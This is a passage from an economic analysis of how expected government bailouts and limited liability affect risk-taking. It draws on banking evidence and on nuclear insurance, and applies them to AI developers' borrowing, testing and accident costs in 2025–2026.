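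In Germany, removing the guarantee seems to have worked as intended for hundreds of small banks. It went wrong at a few large banks that could keep borrowing on the old terms and whose failure the government might not have tolerated. So the German case does not show that removing a guarantee is dangerous in general.

### TARP: safer ratios and riskier loans

In the autumn of 2008, the US government began buying shares in banks under the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). TARP's largest programme for banks invested $205 billion. *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2012) uses a collection of banks' applications to compare the banks that the government approved with those it turned down. Both groups had asked for help, so the comparison is fairer than one between rescued banks and all others.

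The approved banks' ratio of capital to assets rose by 13.6 percent relative to the rejected banks, which made them look safer. But their estimated default risk rose by 21.4 percent, because they had moved into riskier loans and securities. They did not lend noticeably more in total, though they approved more mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income. The average yield on their loans, a rough guide to risk, rose by 23.1 percent relative to the rejected banks.

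Most of this shift took place within asset categories, where it did not affect the capital ratio. A bank that replaces a safe mortgage with a risky one of the same size keeps the same ratio, because both loans are in the same category.

The most useful comparison for studying anticipation effects is between banks that took government capital and banks that were approved for it but never took it. Risk increased about as much in both groups, so neither the capital nor the conditions attached to it can be the main cause. Duchin and Sosyura argue that banks and their investors took approval as a sign that the government would probably protect the bank again. The increase was also larger at big banks, which had more reason to expect a second rescue.

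Officials did not approve banks at random. They may have chosen banks that were about to face larger shocks, and those banks might have become riskier even without help. To address this, Duchin and Sosyura matched banks with similar finances. They also used differences in approval that arose because some banks' locations happened to connect them to a member of the House finance committees. The results were much the same, but this is reassuring only if connected banks did not expect favours before they applied.

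A bank that the government had turned down could also reasonably conclude that it would not be rescued and become more careful, so some of the gap between the two groups may reflect caution among the rejected banks. Expectations of rescue affect risk whether approved banks took more of it or rejected banks took less, but the 21.4 percent figure is not a reliable measure of the effect of approval alone.

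Berger and colleagues judged the same programme more favourably. They studied how much each bank added to *systemic risk*, the danger that the whole financial system fails together. One measure was the estimated capital shortfall a bank would face in a crisis, as a share of its market value. After TARP, this shortfall was 63 percentage points smaller at banks that received money than it would otherwise have been, judging by the rejected banks. That is a very large improvement, since the shortfall averaged 81 percent over the whole period.

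The benefit was strongest in 2009, faded over the next two years and had reversed by 2012. It came mainly from larger banks and banks that had been safer to begin with. Because 86.8 percent of the banks in the sample received money, the comparison depends on a fairly small group that did not.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Berger and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to banks holding more capital, which made them less dependent on debt. A bank can hold more capital and still make riskier loans. The added capital matters more when the worry is imminent collapse, as it was with good reason for the government in 2009, while the riskier loans matter more when the worry is how the bank will behave over the next decade.

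But a firm that only expects a rescue has not yet received any capital. Berger and colleagues excluded from their main analysis the banks that were approved but declined the money, because they wanted to measure the effect of the capital itself. They also accept that their measures cannot fully capture a general rise in expectations of future rescues. Their results are a good argument for injecting capital during a panic, but they provide little evidence that expecting an injection makes firms safer beforehand. The unfunded banks in Duchin and Sosyura's study suggest that it does not.

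### The competitors of protected banks

A guarantee can also affect firms that do not have one. In *Banks without parachutes*, Hakenes and Schnabel (2010) modelled a market in which the government protects only some banks. The protected banks expand and compete harder for deposits, which cuts into the profits of their unprotected rivals. Those rivals then have less to lose by failing, so they take more risk.

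Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel (2011), in *Competition, Risk-shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies*, tested how expected rescue affects risk-taking in a large sample of banks in OECD countries. They used credit ratings to estimate how likely each bank was to receive government support, and worked out how much of each bank's competition came from protected rivals. Banks took considerably more risk when more of their competition came from protected rivals. The protected banks themselves did not take more risk, unless the state owned them.

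The second finding seems to conflict with Dam and Koetter's, but the two studies cover different banks and measure expected support differently. Ratings reflect agencies' views on support, while Dam and Koetter inferred the probability of rescue from actual rescues, most of them at small cooperatives. Another possible explanation is that, among the larger banks that agencies tend to rate, cheap funding raises future profits enough to offset moral hazard, as the value effect predicts.

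The competitor effect also complicates the German comparisons. If ending the guarantees reduced the competitive pressure on private banks, those banks may have become safer. Fischer and colleagues would then have overstated how much riskier the Landesbanken became, because they used other lenders as the comparison group. Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler would have understated how much safer the savings banks became. Neither error would change the direction of the results unless it was very large.

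The mechanism does not depend on deposits, so it could apply to AI. If lenders believed the government would save one developer because the armed forces rely on its models, that developer could borrow cheaply, build more data centres and cut its prices. A rival without such protection would earn less and might take bigger financial risks to keep up. It might also shorten its testing, since it would have less future profit to lose in an accident. A study of only the protected developer would miss both effects.

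### How one rescue changes the next expectation

Few governments announce in advance whom they will save, so investors learn from what happens. In a typical bailout, the state protects a bank's lenders but not its shareholders. If investors expect a bailout, bad news should therefore lower the price of the bank's debt by less than the fall in its share price would suggest. In *Bank Rescues and Bailout Expectations*, Hett and Schmidt (2013) tracked the relationship between debt and share prices at large American financial firms to measure how investors' expectations changed during 2008.

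In March 2008 the Federal Reserve helped JPMorgan buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns by guaranteeing $30 billion of claims. Afterwards, debt prices at investment banks and other large institutions became less sensitive to risk. In September the government let Lehman Brothers fail, partly to restore market discipline, but the sensitivity then almost disappeared. The panic had shown how much damage a large failure could do, and the government soon rescued the insurer AIG and set up TARP.

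This is an example of time inconsistency. Letting Lehman fail did not make the government's threat to let other firms fail credible, because the consequences were so bad that investors doubted it would do so again. The test cannot separate the effect of Lehman's failure from that of the rescues that followed within weeks. It also measures what investors believed and does not show that banks took more risk as a result.

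The bank failures of March 2023 raised the same worry on a smaller scale. Silicon Valley Bank had roughly $200 billion of deposits at the end of 2022, and about 89 percent of that was uninsured, according to Cyprus Mail's *Experts flag moral hazard risk as US intervenes in SVB crisis* (2023). When the bank collapsed, regulators covered its uninsured deposits and those at Signature Bank. The law professor Saule Omarova told American Banker, in *Regulators opened can of worms with Silicon Valley-Signature rescues*, that the government had in effect guaranteed all wholesale deposits.

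Depositors may not have been so sure. In comments collected by the Kent Clark Center, which polls academic economists, Douglas Diamond noted that the run on medium-sized banks continued even after the announcement. John Cochrane argued that guarantees do stop a run, and that moral hazard is a problem to address afterwards. Their comments concern the rescue itself and are not evidence of whether it led banks to make riskier loans. Silicon Valley Bank also shows that removing protection does not guarantee steady market discipline. Most of its deposits were uninsured, so depositors had good reason to watch it, yet they did not stop it from getting into trouble.

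### From banks to AI companies

AI firms, like banks, would probably respond to expected rescues, but the size of the response does not carry over, because banks are unusual in ways that affect the results of each of these studies.

The clearest difference between banks and AI developers is that banks have insured deposits. A bank can attract deposits even when it is taking large risks, because depositors will get their money back regardless. An AI developer has to raise money from shareholders, bond buyers and business partners who have no such protection. Hett and Schmidt found that in 2008 investors stopped pricing banks' risks but went on pricing those of non-financial firms. Moral hazard should therefore be weaker at AI companies than at banks, as long as the AI companies' lenders expect to bear the losses themselves.

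AI developers, however, have no bank-style supervisor, so they could respond more strongly than a bank would if lenders did come to believe in a rescue. The German and American banks in these studies had to hold minimum capital, and officials could inspect their books, stop them from lending or punish their managers. Researchers measured increases in risk despite these controls.

Governments also have less reason to rescue AI companies on generous terms. A bank run can spread to healthy banks in days, which leaves officials little time to negotiate. An AI company's customers do not have deposits that they can all withdraw at once. Its failure could still frighten lenders away from other developers, or hurt the banks and funds that had financed its data centres. But such a crisis would probably take weeks or months to develop, so the government would have more time to replace the managers,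 make shareholders take losses or find a buyer. A developer that expected those terms would have much less reason to take risks in the hope of a rescue.

All of these studies concern financial risk. The finding about TARP banks is the most likely to apply to accident risk. Those banks improved the ratios that regulators watched while choosing riskier loans within each category. Similarly, if a rule required a certain number of weeks of testing, an AI developer could complete those weeks but leave out the most demanding tests.

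## Whether AI companies and their lenders expect a financial rescue

The possibility of a rescue can change what an AI company does only if its managers or lenders expect one. There is little direct evidence of what either group expects. Much of the public argument stems from a few days in November 2025, when a senior OpenAI executive spoke openly about a government guarantee.

### The backstop remark

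On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal event that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments to finance its data centres. When the interviewer asked if she meant a subsidy, she said the help could be a backstop or guarantee. According to ITPro's *‘Governments should not pick winners or losers’*, she said a guarantee would "really drop the cost of the financing" and increase the loan-to-value ratio, the share of an asset's price that a company can borrow.

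Within hours Friar wrote on LinkedIn that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", and that her point was that industry and government both had to help build industrial capacity. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, writing that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, others would take its place. On 7 November, unnamed officials said the administration had no plans to consider a backstop, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

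The press linked Friar's comments to Altman's remark that the government would be the "insurer of last resort". Altman had said this on 17 October, almost three weeks before she spoke, in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler). Cowen noted that the government insures nuclear power plants and asked whether it would end up insuring AI companies too. Altman replied that the government is the insurer of last resort for anything "sufficiently huge", as various financial crises had shown. He expected AI to become that important, but did not want the government to write AI companies' insurance policies.

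Cowen asked about accidents, and Altman drew part of his answer from financial crises. Altman was making a prediction, and people who quoted him as asking for a bailout were wrong. A prediction is better evidence of what managers expect than a request is, because a company may ask for help that it doesn't expect to get. Altman gave no sign that OpenAI was relying on a rescue. When Cowen asked how OpenAI planned for a government that buys shares in private firms, Altman said the company tried to work with capitalism as it currently exists.

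### What OpenAI had asked for

On 18 November Elizabeth Warren (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director. She asked whether officials had prepared an explicit or implicit backstop for any AI company, and listed several requests OpenAI had already made. In March 2025 the company had asked for tax credits, loans and other support. It had also asked the government to extend a tax credit for semiconductor manufacturing to data centres. In a letter of 27 October, nine days before Friar's remark, it had sought loan guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president support industries important to national defence.

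An investment tax credit and a loan guarantee might both lead a company to build too much, but only the guarantee is a backstop. It pays out only if the borrower fails, so it gives lenders less reason to care whether the borrower is sound. A company gets the tax credit for building, whether or not it later fails.

Warren suspected that OpenAI was deliberately tying itself so closely to the government and the economy that the state would have to rescue it. She noted that it lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, more than three dollars for every dollar it earned. She also quoted Altman saying he did not care whether OpenAI burned $500 million or $50 billion a year. This is good evidence that OpenAI was taking financial risks, but weak evidence that it expected a rescue, because a founder who was certain of enormous future profits would say the same thing.

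In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, the AI policy writer Leicht shares some of Warren's suspicion but doubts that OpenAI mainly wanted a bailout. He thinks it gained more from seeming too big to fail, which reassured investors and made politicians reluctant to withdraw their support. Friar's remark damaged that impression by forcing the White House to deny it. Leicht also thinks critics unfairly treated OpenAI's proposals on chip manufacturing and tax credits as bids for a bailout.

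### Bailouts and government shareholdings in 2026

A year later, the argument was about the whole industry. In November 2026, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote that Congress should make clear in advance that taxpayers would not rescue AI companies or their investors. In *No AI company is too big to fail*, Schiff (2026) warned that investors might be gambling on the government bailing them out as it did in 2008, but he offered no evidence that they were. Three days earlier, the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, had asked Democrats to reject public money for the industry under any circumstances (*RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, 2026). Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, had made the electoral case for refusing, arguing that the Obama administration never recovered from the perception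 that it had rescued the bankers.

Other critics said a rescue had already begun. In *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) distinguish overt bailouts, such as cash and credit guarantees, from covert ones, such as looser regulation, tax relief and protection from competition. They count the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act as a covert bailout. The bill, which the Senate passed in November, would make data centres easier to build.

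Easier permits are a bailout only in a loose sense, because they help a company that stays in business, not the lenders of one that fails. In the model, they raise franchise value, which on its own should make a company more careful. But another policy that Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer cite could make a real rescue more likely. In August the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, signalled that it would exempt some data-centre debt from important requirements, which they say makes it easier to package risky debt and sell it throughout the financial system. If more banks and funds own the debt, more of them will lose money when it goes bad, and the government will have a stronger reason to step in.

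President Trump wanted the government to own part of the AI industry. In June he said it might take shares in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). One proposal was for OpenAI to donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. Anthropic did not take part. Chen (2026), in *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*, noted that the parties had not settled the details. By July OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake, according to the Financial Times report described in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). The idea was still only a prospect on 1 November, when Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, objected from the right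 that it would concentrate more power in Washington.

Giving the government shares brings the company no cash and does not oblige the government to save it. At OpenAI's late-2025 valuation of $500 billion, a 5 percent stake would be worth $25 billion. It would not make sense for the government to spend $100 billion to protect that stake, although it might be embarrassed to let a company it partly owned collapse. In the worked example, giving away 5 percent of the firm's future profits raises the chance of distress from 2 to 2.2 percent. If the managers also came to believe there was a 10 percent chance of rescue, the chance of distress would rise to 2.7 percent.

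A government shareholding might matter more for accident risk. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises the problem of regulatory conflicts. A government that owned part of OpenAI would lose money whenever it imposed a rule that reduced the company's profits. If OpenAI expected more lenient treatment as a result, it would have less reason to prevent accidents.

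### Would the government step in?

The moral hazard argument about AI companies has four steps, each of which could be true without the next. First, the companies are so important that the government would not let them fail. Second, their lenders believe this. Third, the lenders therefore charge less interest than the risk justifies. Fourth, the companies use the cheaper credit to take more risk.

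Leicht gives three reasons a government might find it hard to let OpenAI fail. Optimism about AI supports the stock market, and a crash would hurt any president. OpenAI's deals have given many companies and foreign governments an interest in its survival. AI is also becoming a strategic resource. The amount at stake is large by Schiff's later figures, which put AI at 3.6 percent of the American economy and investment in 2026 at nearly $1 trillion, partly funded by banks, insurers and pension funds.

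Sacks replied that competitors could replace a failed company. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, agrees, and describes tech companies as groups of talented people who usefully move to other firms when a company fails. Leicht adds that governments rescue companies for their jobs or their strategic value. American carmakers employed large numbers of voters in Michigan, but OpenAI employs few people, mostly in California. If it failed, others could still use its data centres and chips. A bailout would also be unpopular, and a collapse would cast doubt on the claim that AI was too important to lose.

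These are good reasons to expect the government to let one badly run developer fail. They are less convincing when several developers fail together, as in collective moral hazard. Leicht himself finds it hard to see how the rest of the industry could survive OpenAI's failure, because so many companies depend on its deals. American law also makes a general rescue easier than an individual one. Since 2010 the Federal Reserve has been barred from making emergency loans designed to save a single failing company, but it can still lend through programmes open to many companies.

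Another objection is that executives who own a lot of shares would be foolish to run up debts in the hope of a rescue, because rescues are usually terrible for shareholders. General Motors' shareholders lost everything in 2009, and AIG's had to give up almost 80 percent of the company. But the four-step argument requires only that a rescue would protect lenders. If lenders expect to be repaid, they will lend at low interest rates, which benefits shareholders for as long as the company survives. Shareholders also sometimes keep their shares in a rescue, as the owners of hundreds of banks did under TARP.

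Altman, Sacks and Schiff have all said that taxpayers should not or will not pay for a rescue. *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* (Ruberry 2026), published during a global fall in technology shares, reports that Scott Bessent dismissed the possibility in October 2026 that the AI boom posed systemic risks. If he is right, the government can let AI companies fail without endangering the financial system, but if he is wrong, time inconsistency applies and the promises may be broken in a crisis. In Schiff's account of 2008, senior officials assured Congress that the trouble in risky mortgages was contained, then came back to beg for a bailout, which both parties reluctantly approved.

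The promises still make a rescue somewhat less likely, because supporting one does more political harm to a politician who has publicly refused it. Democrats will control the next Congress, which would have to approve any new money for a rescue. A rescue of one AI developer looks unlikely. Help for lenders in an industry-wide collapse is considerably more plausible, even if politicians rule it out beforehand.

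### Who lends, and on what terms

Big technology companies used to pay for data centres mainly from their profits. Schiff writes that they have turned more to borrowing as their spare cash has shrunk, and Ruberry reports that Meta began spending more cash than it brought in. Smaller data-centre companies borrow against their chips, buildings and expected rent.

Much of this borrowing goes through *special-purpose vehicles*, separate companies set up to own a particular asset and borrow against it. A vehicle might borrow $9 billion to build a data centre and repay its lenders from the rent a technology company has agreed to pay. If the vehicle fails, its lenders can usually claim the data centre but not the technology company's other assets. The arrangement protects the technology company, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to see who will bear the loss, which is Schiff's main complaint.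 The Landesbanken used similar vehicles before 2007.

The arrangement also makes it harder for lenders to the vehicles to predict whom a government would rescue. It could save an AI developer but let the lenders to a half-empty data centre lose their money, or it could support the banks and pension funds that had lent to the vehicles and let the developer close.

Friar's remark suggests that lenders were charging for the risk of default in 2025. She expected a guarantee to cut OpenAI's borrowing costs substantially. If lenders had already been confident of a rescue, a guarantee would not have led them to cut their rates much.

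Researchers could measure an implicit guarantee more directly. Rating agencies often give a bank one rating that includes expected state support and another that leaves it out, and the gap between them shows how much the support is worth. For an AI company, researchers could compare its bond yields with those of a company with similar debts and earnings but no prospect of rescue. Hett and Schmidt's comparison of debt and share prices would also work. Researchers might also look at November 2025, when Sacks ruled out a rescue. If lenders had been counting on one, insuring AI companies' debt should have become more expensive relative to insuring other companies' debt.

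There seems to be no published estimate of this kind for AI borrowers, so the size of any implicit guarantee is unknown, though the available prices set some limits on it. Lenders can insure a bond with a *credit default swap*, in which the buyer pays a yearly fee and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. These fees reached record levels in October 2026, according to KSL's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*, a Reuters story. *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (Dimauro, 2026) reported that investors were buying protection against defaults by Oracle, which runs data centres for other companies, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity for AI models.

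| Borrower | Yearly cost of insuring $100 of bonds | Chance of default within five years | Chance of financial trouble, if lenders see a 50 percent chance of rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $2.88 | 22% | 44% |
| SoftBank, an investor in AI companies | $4.24 | 31% | 61% |
| CoreWeave | more than $10 | more than 60% | impossible |

The default figures for Oracle and SoftBank are based on the common assumption that lenders get back 40 percent of their money after a default, so they lose $60 on every $100. A fee of $2.88 a year per $100 then matches a default risk of 4.8 percent a year, or about 22 percent over five years. The CoreWeave figure comes from Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026).

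The price of insurance against an Oracle default is consistent with two different beliefs. Lenders may see a 22 percent chance of trouble and no prospect of rescue, or a 44 percent chance of trouble and an even chance that the government would step in. CoreWeave's price implies a default risk above 60 percent, so even lenders who were certain that it would get into trouble would put the chance of rescue below 40 percent. This limit is rough, because sellers of insurance also charge for bearing the risk, which makes the price overstate the true chance of default.

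Other prices also suggest lenders do not feel protected. In mid-October CoreWeave's shares fell 15 percent in a day, and its bonds due in 2032 were trading at 77 cents on the dollar. Bonds with a reliable guarantee would have stayed close to full value. According to Econbrowser, the yield on CoreWeave's five-year bond rose from 10 percent in July to 15 percent in October. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* reports that CleanSpark had to offer investors big concessions to finance a data centre, even though it was building the centre for Meta.

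Safer borrowers are paying more too. Blakeley (2026), in *The AI boom is running out of credit*, reports that yields on the highest-rated data-centre bonds rose from below 5 percent at the start of 2026 to nearly 7 percent in November. Some of the rise could come from a general increase in interest rates, which affects bond yields but not the price of default insurance. Bank analysts she cites say such bonds become much harder to sell as yields approach 8 percent.

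Lenders to the weaker companies, then, are not behaving as if the government will pay. The evidence is inconclusive for the strongest companies. Even at record prices, insuring the debts of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia cost far less than insuring Oracle's, but their large profits from other businesses would make their debt cheap to insure without any government guarantee. Rising insurance prices also don't prove that lenders expect no help at all, because prices might have risen further if lenders had ruled it out.

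Expectations of a rescue could also change suddenly, as they did after Lehman Brothers failed. Lenders to AI companies might expect no help if only CoreWeave were struggling, but a lot of help if five large borrowers were failing at once.

The events of November 2026 are hard to use as a test of these beliefs. The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections should have made a bailout less likely, and AI shares fell two days later. But Rahman (2026), in *Nvidia spy drama sparks second stock market shock in a week*, attributes the fall to fears that Democrats would slow the construction of data centres. Nvidia then announced an investigation into reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been the target of a foreign intelligence effort, and Huang resigned within days (ABC News, *Fallout from the Nvidia scandal may dampen the exuberance*, 2026). To measure the effect of a less likely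 bailout, one would have to separate it from the effects of the data-centre fears and the Nvidia scandal.

### What cheaper money would buy

Friar's point about the loan-to-value ratio matters more than her point about interest rates. Suppose a developer has $3 billion of its own to put into data centres. Without a guarantee, lenders will cover 70 percent of the cost at 9 percent interest, so the developer can build $10 billion worth and owe $7 billion. With a guarantee, they will cover 90 percent at 5 percent interest, so the same $3 billion supports $30 billion of data centres and $27 billion of debt.

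If the data centres then lose 15 percent of their value, the developer without the guarantee still has $1.5 billion more in assets than it owes, but the developer with the guarantee owes $1.5 billion more than its data centres are worth. Its interest bill has also risen, from $630 million a year to $1.35 billion, although the rate has nearly halved.

A more cautious company would build the same $10 billion of data centres with the same $7 billion loan, save $280 million a year in interest and become safer. So the last step of the argument depends on whether the company uses the guarantee to borrow more. OpenAI probably would have borrowed more, because its plans were so large that it was limited mainly by how much others would lend it. In November 2025 Altman said OpenAI expected to end the year with annualized revenue of a little over $20 billion and was looking at commitments of about $1.4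 trillion over eight years.

But OpenAI made those plans while its lenders were still charging for risk. Optimism about demand can explain the plans even if OpenAI expected no rescue. If optimism is the main cause, a credible promise of no bailouts would make loans more expensive and might slow construction, but OpenAI's managers would still believe the risk was worth taking.

### From cheaper finance to accidents

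Cheaper finance could also raise accident risk. A developer with more money can buy more computing power, train more capable models and supply them to more customers, so any fault could do more damage. Larger debts also make delay more expensive. In the example above, interest comes to about $113 million a month with the guarantee and $53 million without it. Five more months of testing would therefore cost about $560 million in interest instead of $260 million. Managers would face more pressure to release early as a result.

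Both effects are uncertain, and no study seems to have tested either on AI companies. Extra computing power could go to serving existing models or to safety tests. The guarantee also raises the total interest bill but cuts interest per dollar of data centre by almost 30 percent. A developer would therefore find it easier to wait than before if its data centres were full of paying customers, but would face pressure to release early if customers were slow to arrive.

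A government guarantee would also make lenders less watchful, though they care about accidents only when repayment is at risk. Schiff notes that AI companies may be held liable for damage their agents do. A lender who feared that a court judgment could bankrupt a developer might ask how the company tests its models, but a lender with a guarantee would have no financial reason to ask.

Developers may also expect different treatment after an accident than after a financial failure. In September 2026 Bessent said that the government would not become a "liability shield" for AI labs (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). A developer that believed him but still hoped for financial help would have a reason to borrow more and test more, as in the model with separate choices. But it could not rely on his statement, because in November the White House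 urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents.

The companies under the most financial strain also don't decide how carefully to test frontier models. CoreWeave, for example, rents computers to the developers who do. If a guarantee let CoreWeave borrow at 7 percent instead of 15, its customers might pay less for computing power, but developers would still decide how long to run safety tests.

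## Accident costs that may fall on the state

An AI company can expect public help with the cost of an accident even if nobody expects the government to rescue its lenders. Suppose one of its AI agents shuts down hospital systems in several states. Public emergency teams restore the systems, the government pays relief to victims, and the company pays what the courts order until it runs out of money. Sam Altman's remark that the government is the "insurer of last resort" applies to these costs at least as well as to debts.

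Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, uses the term *charity hazard* for the carelessness that the prospect of government help after a disaster can cause. Besides clean-up and relief, this help may include cheap loans or contracts that let an important industry recover. Such help seems to have been limited after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, though the companies responsible still relied on the government's emergency services. Trout also points out that a bailout is less likely after a disaster that provokes harsh new regulation, so a developer that fears a backlash has less reason to count on one.

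### The judgment-proof problem

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how much care a company takes when it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. If a firm worth $100 billion has an AI system that could cause $1 trillion of harm, its owners take into account at most a tenth of that harm, because the penalty F in the earlier model cannot exceed what the firm can pay.

Suppose this accident has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and a better testing programme would halve that chance for $700 million a year. The programme prevents $5 billion of expected harm a year, so it is well worth the money. But it saves the owners at most $500 million a year, so they don't fund it.

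This calculation assumes *strict liability*, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a *negligence* rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court considers reasonable. If the court would expect the testing programme, the owners have a reason to spend $700 million on it, because doing so removes their liability and spares them an expected loss of $1 billion. Shavell found that a negligence rule can therefore keep some firms careful when strict liability would not. But the court has to know what level of care was reasonable, which is hard when the technology changes every few months.

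The other $900 billion falls on victims, their insurers and taxpayers. Disaster relief for that part does not make the firm more careless, because the firm would not have paid it anyway. For the same reason, a legal limit on liability does not affect the firm's care if the limit is higher than the firm's worth.

The Texas oil industry provides evidence of the judgment-proof problem. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied what happened when the state made producers insure against clean-up costs that they could previously escape through bankruptcy. Small producers did less environmental damage and produced less, while most large ones barely changed. But a large company can recreate the problem by moving dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets.

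### How nuclear operators share the cost

In the early days of commercial nuclear power, American utilities largely refused to build plants because they could not get affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has since extended to 2065. The Act requires operators to carry insurance, makes them share the cost of a large accident and limits what they owe. At first the government promised to cover part of the cost, but Congress later shifted most of that obligation to the industry.

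The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current amounts.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| First | The site's private insurer | $500 million |
| Second | Every reactor owner in the pool | About $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | 5 percent more, or about $750 million in total |
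| Beyond the limit | Nobody, unless Congress approves the money | No set amount |

Suppose a nuclear accident causes $30 billion of damage. The insurer pays the first $500 million and reactor owners across the country pay about $15.8 billion between them, which leaves almost $14 billion uncovered. The Price-Anderson Act has special procedures for Congress to approve further payments but does not specify where the money would come from (Congressional Research Service, *Price-Anderson Act*, 2025).

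The second layer is an unfunded promise by reactor owners to pay after an accident. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* limit the charge to $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. If an owner does not pay, the Commission can pay on the owner's behalf and claim the owner's property. According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), owners also give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

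The owner of a single reactor that caused the $30 billion accident would owe about $166 million to the pool. That is roughly half a percent of the damage, and no more than the owner of any other single reactor would owe. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) argues that operators therefore have no financial reason to consider the dangers of a particular site. Defenders of the limit reply that an operator facing a larger bill would go bankrupt. Legal Planet's *The Story of the Price-Anderson Act* (2011) rejects this argument. The risk of bankruptcy could justify a limit close to what an operator can afford, but a utility worth several billion dollars could pay far more than $166 million.

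Nuclear plant owners still have some financial reason to prevent accidents. The private insurer's engineers inspect each plant and can add a surcharge to its premium. An accident can also destroy an expensive plant or close it for months. LSE (2014) describes research on American plants that found safety did not decline after deregulation gave many owners more to lose from a shutdown. Meltdowns are too rare for such data to show whether they became less likely.

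Sharing the cost should also encourage owners to police each other. Congress introduced cost sharing in 1975, but the owners did not set up an effective inspection body until after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Trout considers that body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an unusually successful case of self-regulation. Earth Track, which studies energy subsidies, finds the theory interesting but far from proven, because American reactors have had several near misses since then.

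No accident has exhausted the first layer of insurance under the Price-Anderson Act, according to the Congressional Research Service. Three Mile Island, the largest case, cost the insurers about $71 million. All large American plants operate under the Act and have federal inspectors, so no comparison group exists to isolate the effect of the Act's liability limit on safety. The limit's effect on the amount of nuclear power is clearer, since utilities had been unwilling to build without it. Heyes and Liston-Heyes, in *Capping Environmental Liability*, treat the limit as a subsidy to nuclear power over other sources of energy.

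### When insurance makes companies more careful

Insurance creates moral hazard, but it also gives the insurer a reason to inspect its customers, set conditions and charge careless ones more. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI products, asks when these measures outweigh the moral hazard. The company did not fund the research.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that compulsory insurance tends to reduce risk when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and to weaken the incentive to be careful when they cannot. Suppose a developer pays $200 million a year for $2 billion of cover. If six months of testing would reduce the premium by $50 million, the developer has a new reason to test. But if every developer pays the same premium however much it tests, insurance removes a reason to prevent the first $2 billion of damage.

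Trout's other conditions concern the type of accident, the law and the insurance market. Frontier AI meets only some of them.

| Insurance is more likely to reduce harm when | Frontier AI in practice |
|---|---|
| Accidents are rare, very large and hurt outsiders | True of the disasters that most worry experts |
| A few customers hold large policies | There are few developers, but their policies generally exclude such disasters or cover little of the cost |
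| The insurer can tell careful customers from careless ones | Difficult, because past losses are few and the technology changes quickly |
| Liability is strict and clear | Mostly untrue so far |
| One specialist insurer covers the industry, ideally with its customers as owners | No such insurer exists for AI disasters |

Outsiders, unlike customers, cannot protect themselves by switching to a safer product. Insurers can reduce claims by making the firms they insure safer or by helping them hide their mistakes, and some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who buried damaging information. Hiding carelessness is less useful under strict liability, because the developer has to pay however careful it was. This is a reason to prefer strict liability despite the advantage of negligence in Shavell's model.

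Insurers have sometimes judged the risk of rare disasters well. A 1981 study calculated that nuclear premiums implied one serious reactor accident in 400 years of operation, while the official estimate was one in 20,000 years. Later accident data showed that the insurers were closer. But insurers failed to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, and AI could also cause disasters they don't foresee.

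Trout estimates that a single company can insure at most about $20 billion. The largest technology companies could pay a claim of that size themselves, but some start-ups probably could not, which would make them judgment-proof. Trout concludes that the race for customers distorts developers' decisions more than being judgment-proof does, and doubts that Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. This doubt is an intuition rather than evidence. The conclusion also applies only to accidents costing about $20 billion, since that amount would cover only 2 percent of a $1 trillion disaster.

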